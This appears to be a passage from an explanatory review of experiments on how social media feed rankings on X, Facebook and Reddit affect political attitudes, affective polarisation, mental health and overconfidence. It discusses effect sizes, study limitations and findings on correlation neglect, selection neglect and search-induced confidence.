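
| Started on | Assigned to | Investigating Trump unacceptable | No positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Ranked | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Ranked | Ranked | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Ranked | Chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% |

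Only the people who started on the chronological feed and stayed there differed from the other groups. Those who switched to the ranked feed ended up with attitudes close to those of its long-term users, including the long-term users who left it. We would expect this pattern if the algorithm had a lasting effect that was mostly complete within weeks. However, the researchers asked about Trump and Ukraine only in the second survey, so they could not measure how any individual's answers changed.

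There is good evidence for the first step, that the algorithm shows people more activists. At the end of each survey, some participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Activists wrote 27.3 per cent of the posts in the ranked feed, against 21.5 per cent in the chronological one. News organisations' share fell from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent, and liberal ones only from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent. So the ranked feed was more conservative than the chronological feed, but it still contained nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. (Democrats outnumbered Republicans among the participants by more than two to one.)

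There is less evidence on which accounts people follow. After the second survey, the researchers collected lists of the accounts followed by the 2,387 participants who had agreed to share their usernames, and only 556 of these participants had started on the chronological feed. Within this small group, those who switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists than those who stayed, by 0.18 SD, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.32. They showed no significant increase in following liberal accounts. Among people who had started on the ranked feed, switching made no difference to the kinds of accounts they followed.

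The new accounts also showed up in the chronological feed. Conservative accounts' share of the posts there was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for those who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment. But the result comes from the 599 people who ran the extension after the second survey. If a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, it rests on only about 150 people, so the range of uncertainty is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

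Even if these results are accurate, they do not establish that following activists changed people's opinions. The ranked feed may have changed opinions directly, and people who became more conservative may then have followed more conservative accounts. The results also do not show how long-term users of the ranked feed first found the accounts they follow. Those users kept following similar accounts after leaving the ranked feed, but people may rarely unfollow accounts, however they found them.

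The researchers never turned the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, so they did not directly test whether its effects persist. Even so, Nature Asia (2026) states that the effects endure after the algorithm is removed, and the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) states that users kept following activists after it was switched off. To test persistence directly, the researchers would have to give chronological users the ranked feed for seven weeks, return them to the chronological feed, and survey them again some weeks later.

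Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. Users have to choose the chronological feed, and the 24 per cent who had done so were somewhat older, more often white and more often university-educated, and used X more for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on these characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, people who turn off a default because they like to be in control might also react differently to what the algorithm shows them.

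The idea that first exposure to the algorithm has a lasting effect faces another difficulty. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and it was the default in 2023, so many of the chronological users had probably seen it before and should already have been affected. They may have left the ranked feed too quickly to follow many new accounts, or the 2023 algorithm may have promoted different accounts from the one they had left. The experiment cannot show whether either explanation is true.

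If the explanation is right, it could also account for the results on Facebook and Instagram, where participants were already used to ranked feeds and kept their friends and followed pages when the order changed. It could explain why leaving Facebook reduced issue polarisation in 2018, since people who leave also stop seeing the accounts they follow, but the larger experiment in 2020 did not reproduce that result. The platforms also differ in ways that make the explanation unnecessary. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the key difference was in the platforms' dynamics and business models. In his view, X's algorithm promoted whatever got the most engagement, which at that time happened to be more conservative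 content.

### A shift to the right without more hostility

X's algorithm shifted opinion in one direction but did not change affective polarisation, so a researcher who measured only affective polarisation would have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect.

It is less clear whether the gap between the parties' opinions stayed the same, because the shift may have been one-sided. Suppose there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, who average 30 and 70 on a scale of conservatism. If Republicans move 4 points to the right and Democrats do not move, the gap grows from 40 to 44. The overall average rises by 2, as it would if everyone had moved 2 points to the right, so we cannot distinguish the two cases using a combined index for all users.

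The results on X look more like a one-sided shift. Gauthier and colleagues analysed Democrats separately from Republicans and independents, and found that the shift came almost entirely from Republicans and independents. If this difference is real, the algorithm may have increased attitude polarisation on these issues while leaving affective polarisation unchanged. The researchers warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. Very few Democrats thought the investigations of Trump were unacceptable to begin with, which may also make differences in their answers harder to detect.

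The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent, but their views hardly changed. For Republicans and independents, the share rose only from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent, yet their opinions changed more, perhaps because they were readier to believe what they read. This pattern does not fit a simple filter bubble, although the algorithm did favour activists from each user's own side in both groups.

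The same distinction applies to the Facebook results, because Nyhan and colleagues scored people's policy views by how well they matched their own ideology. If everyone had moved slightly to the right, conservatives' scores would have risen and liberals' scores fallen, so the average might not have changed. This matters little in an experiment that altered both sides' feeds in the same way, but such a score could miss the main effect of an algorithm that favours one side.

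## What happens when the ranking rewards different content, and whether small effects add up

To directly test the conflict account, in which hostile content in particular is to blame, researchers have to sort posts by their content. Other changes to the feed don't isolate hostile content. A chronological feed removes engagement ranking but still shows any insults people's contacts post, and a feed with fewer like-minded sources can still show the angriest posts from those that remain. Language models have made sorting by content practical because they can assess every post in a feed while the page loads.

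### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tried this with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. *Science* published the final version in November 2025.

In the experiment reported in the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), each participant installed a browser extension. When they opened X's "For You" feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server. Software there picked out the political posts, and a language model checked each one for eight features that earlier researchers had identified as threats to democracy. These include animosity towards the other party, support for partisan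 violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and biased treatment of facts. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. The server then returned the feed in its new order. The process added about three seconds when the feed first opened, including in the control groups, and did not require X's cooperation.

The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts so far down some participants' feeds that these participants saw 91 per cent fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to some participants' feeds, so that they saw 23 per cent more than the control group. The extra posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's politics. Everybody kept their usual feed for three days, and the altered feeds then ran for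 seven.

The table gives differences from the control groups, in points on 0-to-100 scales. Participants rated the other party the day after the experiment. They also rated it, and their own emotions, in small surveys that the extension placed among the posts.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, a day later | 2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while reading | 3.2 | −2.6 |
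| Anger while reading | −5.1 | 5.1 |
| Sadness while reading | −3.7 | 4.4 |

All eight differences are statistically significant, and Democrats and Republicans reacted in much the same way. The estimates in the top row are imprecise, with margins of error running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for fewer hostile posts and from −0.17 to −4.79 for more. But the two experiments involved different people, and both found a change in the predicted direction. If hostile posts had no effect, both would reach significance in that direction only about once in 1,600 attempts. Nearly three quarters of the participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly.

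The effect was not proportional to the number of hostile posts added or removed. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. The reduced group saw roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day and the increased group about 4 more, yet warmth changed by similar amounts in both groups. One possible reason is that the inserted posts were more intense, as ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a large difference between the two effects.

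The inserted posts matched the reader's politics, so people became colder towards their opponents after reading posts from their own side. This effect does not require a backlash against opposing views, so a feed can cause the damage described in the conflict account without showing anyone a post by an opponent.

The changes in emotion seem to have been brief. When the researchers asked afterwards how often people had felt angry or sad while reading social media that week, they found no significant differences. Warmth towards the other party still differed a day later, but the researchers did not check whether the difference lasted longer.

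The preprint found no significant differences in time spent, likes or reposts. But in the published version, according to ScienceBlog, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, though they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. Likes can fall while the rate rises if people see fewer posts. Someone who likes 5 of 100 posts one day and 4 of 70 the next has given fewer likes but liked a larger share. A company that earns money from the time people spend on its platform would still count the drop in time as a loss.

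This experiment may have found an effect on affective polarisation when the Facebook experiments did not because it changed different content. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, whereas reducing animosity has a measurable effect. This fits the Facebook experiment that cut like-minded sources by a third, since it barely changed the share of uncivil posts. But the participants also differed. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. About a third of the posts that participants saw were political, compared with 7 per cent for the median American on Facebook in 2020. The experiment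 also took place in the weeks around the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race, when political posts may have had an unusually strong effect.

### Five alternative rankings over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the experiment by Stray and colleagues with 9,386 participants, ran much longer, from September 2024 to February 2025, and covered Facebook, Reddit and X together. The researchers tested five ranking systems, three from a competition they held for new systems and two of their own. Most of them promote "bridging" content, meaning posts that people on both sides are likely to value or that show qualities such as curiosity and compassion. The table gives each system's effect on the index of affective polarisation.

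| Ranking system | What it did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Raised compassionate or reasoned posts and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised the same kinds of posts without penalising toxic ones | Lower, not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Lower, not significant |
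| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Lower, not significant |

The fall of 0.027 SD, or about 1.5 degrees on the thermometer, was the average effect of all five systems. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers acknowledge in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the differences between the systems are too small to say which is best, but they are encouraged that all five estimates point the same way. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers compared every system with the same control group. If the people in that group happened to become unusually hostile, all five systems would appear to work.

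The pooled result may also be due to chance. A strict correction for testing ten outcomes would require a p-value below 0.005, but the researchers report the fall in affective polarisation only as significant at the 5 per cent level. The result therefore needs repeating.

The gap between the parties narrowed because people became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. They also became slightly more trusting of people in general, by 1.7 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues note that their 1.5 degrees is close to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 1.5 degrees includes some of the cooling towards people's own party. The files released with the earlier experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), include participants' ratings of their own party before the experiment but not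 after it, so the 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party alone.

People with the new rankings spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X, except under the Diverse Approval system, which reduced time on X. All these changes are under half a minute, and the researchers do not know why X differed. Even so, the increase on X is evidence against the common assumption that a platform's own ranking already maximises the time people spend there.

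Users liked the new feeds slightly less. The researchers asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. An index of their answers fell by 0.038 SD on average, and by more for Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). Both systems added posts from unfamiliar accounts, and Challenging Stereotypes removed other posts to make room, so users may have lost material they valued. The system that raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones did not significantly worsen people's experience, and it reduced polarisation by almost as much as Add News.

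Several other outcomes did not change significantly, including well-being, empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence, and knowledge of the news. Even people whose feeds contained extra news did no better at telling real headlines from altered ones, though each survey tested them on only five. People also did not change their estimates of how much the other side supported violence. Their feelings towards the other side improved without any detectable correction of these estimates, although a calmer feed might be expected to correct them if hostile feeds increase dislike by making opponents seem more extreme. The questions covered only violence, so people may have revised other beliefs about their opponents.

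The extension worked only on desktop computers. People qualified if they did at least 30 per cent of their social media use on a desktop, so some participants saw ordinary feeds on their phones most of the time. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, told participants to use X only in the browser. If the effect depends on how much of a person's feed changes, the desktop results understate what a platform could achieve by changing its app.

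Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis. Of these, 5,700 answered the survey before the election and only 3,739 answered the last one in January, although the plan had allowed for up to 12,000. The comparison between the groups remains fair, but the dropout made the estimates less precise. It also means the results describe people willing to keep a researcher's software on their computers for months, and 62 per cent of them were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

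An effect of 0.027 SD is in the direction the conflict account claims and as small as the sceptics predicted. It is also compatible with the null results from the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources and the comparison of X's two feeds, because neither study was precise enough to rule out an effect this small.

### How much a degree and a half matters

Stray and colleagues' comparison with two and a half years of rising polarisation gives a useful sense of scale, but it depends on the period chosen. They use the long-run rise of 0.6 degrees a year. Boxell and colleagues estimate a rise of 0.93 degrees a year after 2000, and at that rate the same result would be equivalent to 1.6 years.

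The experimental estimate is also uncertain. If the thermometer result only just passes the 5 per cent significance test, its margin of error stretches from near zero to about twice the estimate, and the true effect could equal anything from a few weeks to about five years of the rise in polarisation. The comparison is also between a change among volunteers with desktop computers and a trend in the whole population. It does not show that feeds caused two and a half years of the rise, because changing a feed could reduce polarisation that had other causes.

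A new ranking may change polarisation only once, while a trend continues from year to year. If affective polarisation kept rising by 0.6 degrees a year, a single fall of 1.5 degrees would offset two and a half years of the rise without slowing it.

Whether the effect happens once or keeps growing depends on how quickly it fades. Suppose a calmer feed narrows the gap between the parties by the same amount each month, and some share of the earlier improvement wears off. The table shows three versions of this model, with the monthly amount chosen so that in each one the gap has narrowed by 1.5 degrees after six months.

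| Share that wears off each month | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A six-month experiment could therefore produce the same figure whether the eventual effect is very small or very large. The evidence so far fits the bottom row best. Piccardi and colleagues found a change of two degrees after a week, and Stray and colleagues did not find a larger one after several months, though they tested different rankings. Stray and colleagues also think they measured a stable end state, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months. However, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge described the effects as "potentially compounding" when it announced the results. Both statements can be true only if the further growth comes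 from something other than each user's own response to the feed, such as changes in what other people post.

A small effect may still be worth having if it lasts, even if it doesn't grow. Researchers have tried many brief interventions to reduce hostility, such as showing people an advertisement or arranging a conversation, and on average these narrow the thermometer gap by 5.4 degrees. But the effects wear off, and someone has to repeat the intervention for each person. A platform can change its ranking for every user at once and leave the change in place.

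Small shifts in an average can also matter at the extremes. If affective polarisation follows a bell curve, 2.28 per cent of people are more than two standard deviations above the average. Lowering everyone's score by 0.027 SD would reduce that share to 2.13 per cent. On a platform with 100 million users, about 140,000 people would drop below that threshold. This calculation assumes that the most hostile users respond as much as everyone else, but the average effect doesn't show whether they do. It is also unclear whether crossing the threshold changes how anyone behaves, and the experiment found no significant change in support for partisan violence.

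### What an experiment on individuals leaves out

Both experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people scattered among millions. Everyone they followed still had the ordinary ranking and still wrote posts to suit it. If a platform changed the ranking for all its users, each person would also be affected by how the new ranking changed other people.

Some of this influence would come from friends. Stray and colleagues point to research suggesting that less polarised people like and share less polarising material, so a person with a calmer feed may make other people's feeds calmer too. Suppose that each one-degree fall in a person's hostility changes their posts enough to lower their contacts' hostility by an average of 0.2 degrees. If those contacts then influence others in the same way, an initial fall of 1.5 degrees becomes 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.06 + …, or about 1.9 degrees. At a rate of 0.5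 instead of 0.2, the total would be 3 degrees. These rates are invented, and the experiment could not measure the real one because most of the participants' friends were not taking part.

Ranking may also influence what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have neglected this effect and concentrated on whether a feed changes its reader. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience, people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of messages gradually changes for everyone. For example, a politician who gets 40,000 views for a sneer and 10,000 for an explanation has a reason to sneer more often.

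An experiment on individuals cannot detect how ranking changes what politicians write. Suppose years of engagement ranking have led politicians to write in a way that makes all their readers 5 degrees colder towards the other party, and that the ranked feed adds another 1.5 degrees by putting the worst posts first. If researchers give some users a different ranking, they will find an effect of 1.5 degrees. Both groups still read posts by the same politicians, so the comparison leaves out the 5 degrees. The politicians also have no reason to change how they write, since a few thousand participants make no visible difference to their audience.

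Clementson uses this argument to explain how experiments can find little short-term persuasion even when the risks to public debate as a whole are serious. The article is a commentary and does not measure the size of the effect. The argument is plausible because people can see which of their posts do well, and Stray and colleagues cite cases in which content creators adapted to a ranking. But like Törnberg's theory of partisan sorting, it is hard to test with the usual experiments.

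Researchers could test whether small effects add up by changing the ranking for whole communities at once and comparing them with other communities, including what their members write. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets its users choose between rankings. These feeds would put alternative rankings into everyday use, but people who choose a calmer feed probably differ from those who do not, so the results would be harder to interpret than those of a randomised experiment.

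### How the effect could shrink or have other costs

The effect could also be smaller if a whole platform adopted the change. Writers might learn to satisfy the new formula without becoming less hostile, for instance by putting an attack on the other party inside a compassionate personal story. Stray and colleagues' software rated posts by writers who did not know it existed, and it may work less well once writers have a reason to get around it. Users who want the arguments back could look for them on another site. A change that has a clear effect in the last months of an election campaign might also do little in a quieter year.

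A calmer feed may also harm its users in ways that measures of polarisation miss. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) studied 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. For randomly chosen users, a browser extension hid every post or comment with a toxicity score above 0.33, which roughly corresponds to a prediction that more than a third of human judges would call it toxic.

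The researchers found that hiding toxic posts made people's mental health worse. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points. The difference was still there in a follow-up survey at twelve weeks. The extension hid an equal share of posts at random for another group, whose symptoms did not change, so the harm came from losing toxic posts in particular.

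Loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD, may explain this. Much of what the software hid was part of people's social lives. Someone who no longer sees a friend's furious post about the election avoids the anger but also knows less about what the friend is going through. Hidden posts with a clear political leaning usually matched the user's own, and symptoms rose more among people whose feeds were mostly posts by ordinary users rather than by celebrities and organisations. People who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic rather than around friends, showed almost no change.

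This small experiment's results differ from those of Stray and colleagues, who found no significant change in well-being. The difference may come from the questions, since one team asked about symptoms and the other about how cheerful, calm and rested people felt. It may also matter that the smaller experiment's extension hid toxic posts entirely, whereas a ranking can move them lower in the feed, where people can still scroll to them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues do not oppose moderation, and point to evidence that reducing hateful content online can prevent hate crimes. They suggest that platforms could label toxic posts and let users decide whether to open them, or treat posts by friends more leniently than posts by influencers and institutions.

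## Whether feeds and search make people surer than their evidence warrants

The large experiments on Facebook and X mainly measured opinions, hostility and knowledge, so most of the evidence on whether feeds make people surer of their views comes from laboratories and surveys. Researchers have studied two mistakes that a feed might encourage: counting the same information several times, and failing to allow for information that never appeared. They have also tested whether people who search the web or skim headlines think they know more than they do.

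### Clarity and correctness

Someone who says they are certain about nuclear power may mean that they are sure what their opinion is, or that they are sure it is right. Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007), in *Unpacking attitude certainty*, call the first kind of certainty "clarity" and the second "correctness". They found that people's answers to questions about the two formed separate clusters, and that the two can have different causes. According to Niedbala, Hohman and Elleby (2018), in *When i'm right you're wrong*, people gain clarity by repeating an attitude to themselves and a sense of correctness by learning that most others agree.

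Social media may make people surer of what their opinion is (clarity) and surer that it is right (correctness). Someone who posts the same opinion every week may gain clarity, and the likes that follow may add a sense of correctness. An echo chamber could also raise the sense of correctness in someone who never posts, because almost everyone there seems to agree. But reading other people's statements of a view may not raise clarity the way repeatedly stating it oneself does.

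Feeling that one's attitude is correct seems to affect how people treat their opponents more than being clear about what that attitude is. *Attitude Certainty and Conflict Style* reports that people who felt their attitude was the right one were more inclined to send competitive messages to someone who disagreed, but clarity did not predict this. A feed that exaggerated how many people agree with a user might therefore make arguments nastier without changing anyone's opinion. A survey that asked only "How certain are you?" would not show which kind of certainty had risen.

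Agreement can be good evidence when people reach it independently. If a hundred people separately count the coins in a jar and get the same number, each has reason to be surer of it, but if ninety-nine of them copied the first person's answer, their agreement adds no evidence.

### Counting one report several times

Suppose a source is right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a reader starts 50 per cent sure that a claim is true. When the source reports that it is true, this multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, and takes the reader from 50 to 70 per cent. A second, equally reliable source that investigated separately would multiply the odds by 2.33 again, but a post that copies the first report should not change them.

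| Reports seen | Belief if all are independent | Belief if all are copies of one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 70% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 70% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 70% |

A reader who sees five copies of one source's claim and treats them as independent is 98.6 per cent sure, but will be right only 70 per cent of the time. The reader is overconfident by nearly 29 points, even though the source is fairly reliable and nobody has lied.

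Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. It is easy to make on a feed, where several newspapers may have rewritten the same agency report and friends may have shared it with comments of their own. A recommender that looks for posts similar to those a user has already read could make such repetition more common. (Some theorists analyse chatbots that agree with their users in a similar way.)

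Most reports are neither fully independent nor exact copies. A formula in Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015), *Overconfidence in Political Behavior*, gives the number of independent reports that n overlapping ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are always identical. When ρ is 0.8, five reports provide only as much evidence as 1.19 independent ones. A reader who thinks ρ is 0.2 treats them as if they provided as much as 2.78.

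Ortoleva and Snowberg use this error to explain why some people hold extreme views. They give the example of a woman who judges the national economy by how many of her neighbours are out of work. If they all lost their jobs when one factory closed, she has learned little about the country. If she treats each neighbour as a separate piece of evidence, she will conclude that the whole economy is in a dire state and support more drastic policies.

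In the model, everyone starts at the political centre and moves towards the average of their experiences, going further if they think those experiences are more informative. Suppose the starting view carries as much weight as one independent report, and a person's five experiences average one unit to the right of centre. If the person allows for the overlap, they give the five experiences a combined weight of 1.19, and their opinion ends up at 1.19 / (1 + 1.19), or 0.54. If they underestimate the overlap as above, the weight is 2.78 and their opinion ends up at 2.78 / (1 + 2.78), or 0.74. Someone with the opposite experiences moves equally far to the left, so the gap between the two grows from 1.09 to 1.47. Each person's evidence is the same in both cases, so the wider gap comes entirely from their overconfidence.

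### Overconfidence and extreme opinions in surveys

Ortoleva and Snowberg tested the link using 2,868 people's answers to a 2010 survey of American adults. Respondents guessed the current unemployment and inflation rates and those a year later, and rated their confidence in each guess on a six-point scale. The researchers worked out how much confidence went with each level of accuracy and treated any confidence beyond that as overconfidence. This score shows only that a person is more confident than others who guessed equally well. To conclude that people with high scores are *over*confident, Ortoleva and Snowberg rely on earlier research in which almost everyone overestimated the precision of what they knew.

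People whose overconfidence was one standard deviation higher had political opinions that were 0.12 to 0.28 standard deviations more extreme, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. Overconfidence was about as strongly associated with extreme opinions as income and education were, and more consistently. Overconfident people were also more likely to vote, which would give their opinions extra weight in elections.

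In a smaller survey of 989 people in 2011, the association with extreme opinions was 0.17 SD for general knowledge questions, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, and 0.16 SD for questions about the economy. The researchers used this survey to address the possible objection that questions about unemployment are themselves political, so people with strong views might answer them more confidently.

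In the 2010 survey, older people and those who got news from more kinds of media were also more overconfident. This fits the model, because a longer life or more news brings more overlapping experiences. But overconfidence could also lead people to seek more news, because in the same model overconfident people overestimate how much each new item will teach them.

The association between overconfidence and extreme opinions has a similar problem. Holding an extreme view may make people confident, or something else may cause both. Ortoleva and Snowberg acknowledge that their interpretation requires correlation neglect to be something like a personality trait that forms early and does not respond to politics. Their data cannot test whether it is. The link was stronger on the right than on the left in 2010, but this may be specific to that period. *Are conservatives overconfident?*, by the same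 researchers, reports that conservatives and liberals seem to have been equally overconfident in 1980 and before.

The survey is good evidence that overconfidence and extreme opinions go together, but it is not evidence about ranking. Its news questions covered blogs, television, radio and newspapers, and it did not compare people with different feeds.

### Overlooking what the feed leaves out

Even if every post is accurate and independent, a feed can mislead people by showing them an unrepresentative selection. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tests whether people correct for this. Participants in a laboratory at the University of Bonn were asked to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random by a computer from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100.

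The computer then revealed more numbers, favouring those that supported the participant's guess. After a guess of "above", it showed all the remaining numbers over 100, adding lower ones only if there were fewer than three of these. After a guess of "below", it did the reverse. Finally, the participant estimated the average and could earn more money for a more accurate estimate. Participants knew the rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

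In one round the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 90 and 50, and participants saw a 150 first. Those who guessed "above" then saw the other three high numbers, but not the 90 or the 50. They could work out that both hidden numbers were below 100, so each had to be 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. The best estimate was therefore (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130, and the median answer was 120.

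A control group saw the same numbers, plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden one. This reminded them that the hidden numbers existed but gave them no extra information. Their median answer was 110, which was correct.

The same error can make people disagree. If a participant had seen the 50 first in that round and guessed "below", the computer would have shown them the 90 and two of the four high numbers. They would have averaged what they saw and estimated about 100. Two people could therefore disagree by 30 points about the same six numbers, when the best estimate for both was about 110.

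Enke scored each answer on a scale from 0, for fully allowing for the hidden numbers, to 1, for ignoring them. Across eight rounds, the selective display raised the score by about 0.4 to 0.6. Just over half of the participants used a consistent method, and 87 per cent of these either allowed for the hidden numbers fully or ignored them completely. Practice did not help, even when participants learned the right answer after each round.

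Many participants seem not to have thought about the hidden numbers. When Enke added a hint to pay attention to them, the average neglect score fell from 0.50 to 0.30. People neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to add up, even though correcting for the hidden numbers was no harder. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found selection neglect in a game where people decided on investments after seeing how other people's had turned out.

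Enke measured people's estimates but not how sure they were of them. However, in an earlier version of the experiment, participants could revise their answers after seeing those of two other people, and most kept their own. Enke takes this as a sign that they were very confident in how they saw the problem.

Users of a real feed have a harder task because they usually know neither the rule nor how many posts it has left out. A reader who takes a rival party's ten most provocative posts as typical makes the same mistake as the participants who averaged the visible numbers. But people who realise that a system has selected information for them may become warier. Zhong and Deng, in *When Personalization Backfires*, showed 200 people the same product reviews, described either as a general summary or as a selection matched to the reader's preferences. People were less confident in their decisions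 when they thought the reviews had been matched to them, apparently because they wondered what was missing and what the system's purpose was. A personalised feed may therefore cause more overconfidence when its users don't notice the personalisation.

### Searching the web and feeling knowledgeable

Search engines might inflate confidence in another way, by making people mistake what they can look up for what they know. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) tested this in nine experiments. In the basic design, some participants searched the internet for explanations of everyday matters and others did not. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

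The effect remained when Fisher and colleagues equalised the time people spent and the content they read, and when the search had turned up no useful answer. Those who had searched also expected their brains to be more active while they answered the unrelated questions, which suggests they were rating what was in their heads rather than what they could find online. The researchers also ruled out a general rise in confidence, and traced the effect to the act of querying a search engine.

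Searching for information about one topic should not teach anyone about an unrelated one, so the higher ratings were probably unjustified. But Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that the researchers did not ask participants to give the explanations. The people who searched may therefore have been overconfident, or merely less modest than the others.

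Mattes and Pieschl had 166 people write explanations, such as why cloudy nights are warmer, sometimes with the internet and sometimes without. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after writing, and independent raters scored the explanations from 0 to 7. With the internet, people overestimated their score by 0.60 points before writing and 0.55 after, compared with 0.25 both times without it. The difference between the two conditions was small, at 0.19 SD before writing and 0.16 SD after, and was significant at the 5 per cent level only because the researchers used one-sided tests.

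Participants judged themselves more accurately once they had seen the raters' scoring guide. Some of their apparent overconfidence may therefore have come from differences between their idea of a good explanation and the raters'. Someone who can explain to a child how the heart pumps blood may reasonably feel confident, but still get a low mark from a rater who expected more detail.

The effect of searching on people's ratings of themselves has held up better. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated it in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their own ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. This is a reason not to apply the finding to feeds, because someone scrolling through Facebook reads what appears without searching for it and so is more like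 the people who gave themselves lower ratings.

### Skimming news on Facebook

Most people who see a news story on Facebook read only the preview, which consists of a headline, a picture and a sentence or two. In *A Little Bit of Knowledge*, Anspach, Jennings and Arceneaux (2019) tested whether previews make people think they know more than they do. They randomly assigned 990 Americans to read a newspaper article about genetically modified food, to look at a mock Facebook feed with four previews, including one for that article, or to read nothing. Everyone then answered six factual questions on the subject and estimated how many they had got right.

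The researchers also measured "need for affect", the tendency to seek out strong emotions, because they expected people who score high on it to trust their gut feeling about what they know. The table shows the results for people with an average need for affect.

| What people read | Questions right | Questions they thought they had right | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.83 | 2.74 | 0.91 |
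| Facebook previews | 2.06 | 2.66 | 0.60 |
| Full article | 3.71 | 3.73 | 0.02 |

In the study by Anspach and colleagues, reading previews reduced overconfidence on average, because it taught people a little without raising their opinion of their own knowledge. Preview readers still overestimated their knowledge, as the paper emphasises, but by less than people who had read nothing.

Need for affect made a difference only among people who saw the previews. Those who scored lowest on it judged their knowledge accurately, while those who scored highest overestimated theirs by about one question. This fits the researchers' prediction that previews would mislead emotional readers more than others. But people who had read nothing also overestimated their knowledge by nearly one question, whatever their need for affect. The previews therefore seem to have made the least emotional readers more realistic,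 without making the most emotional ones much more overconfident.

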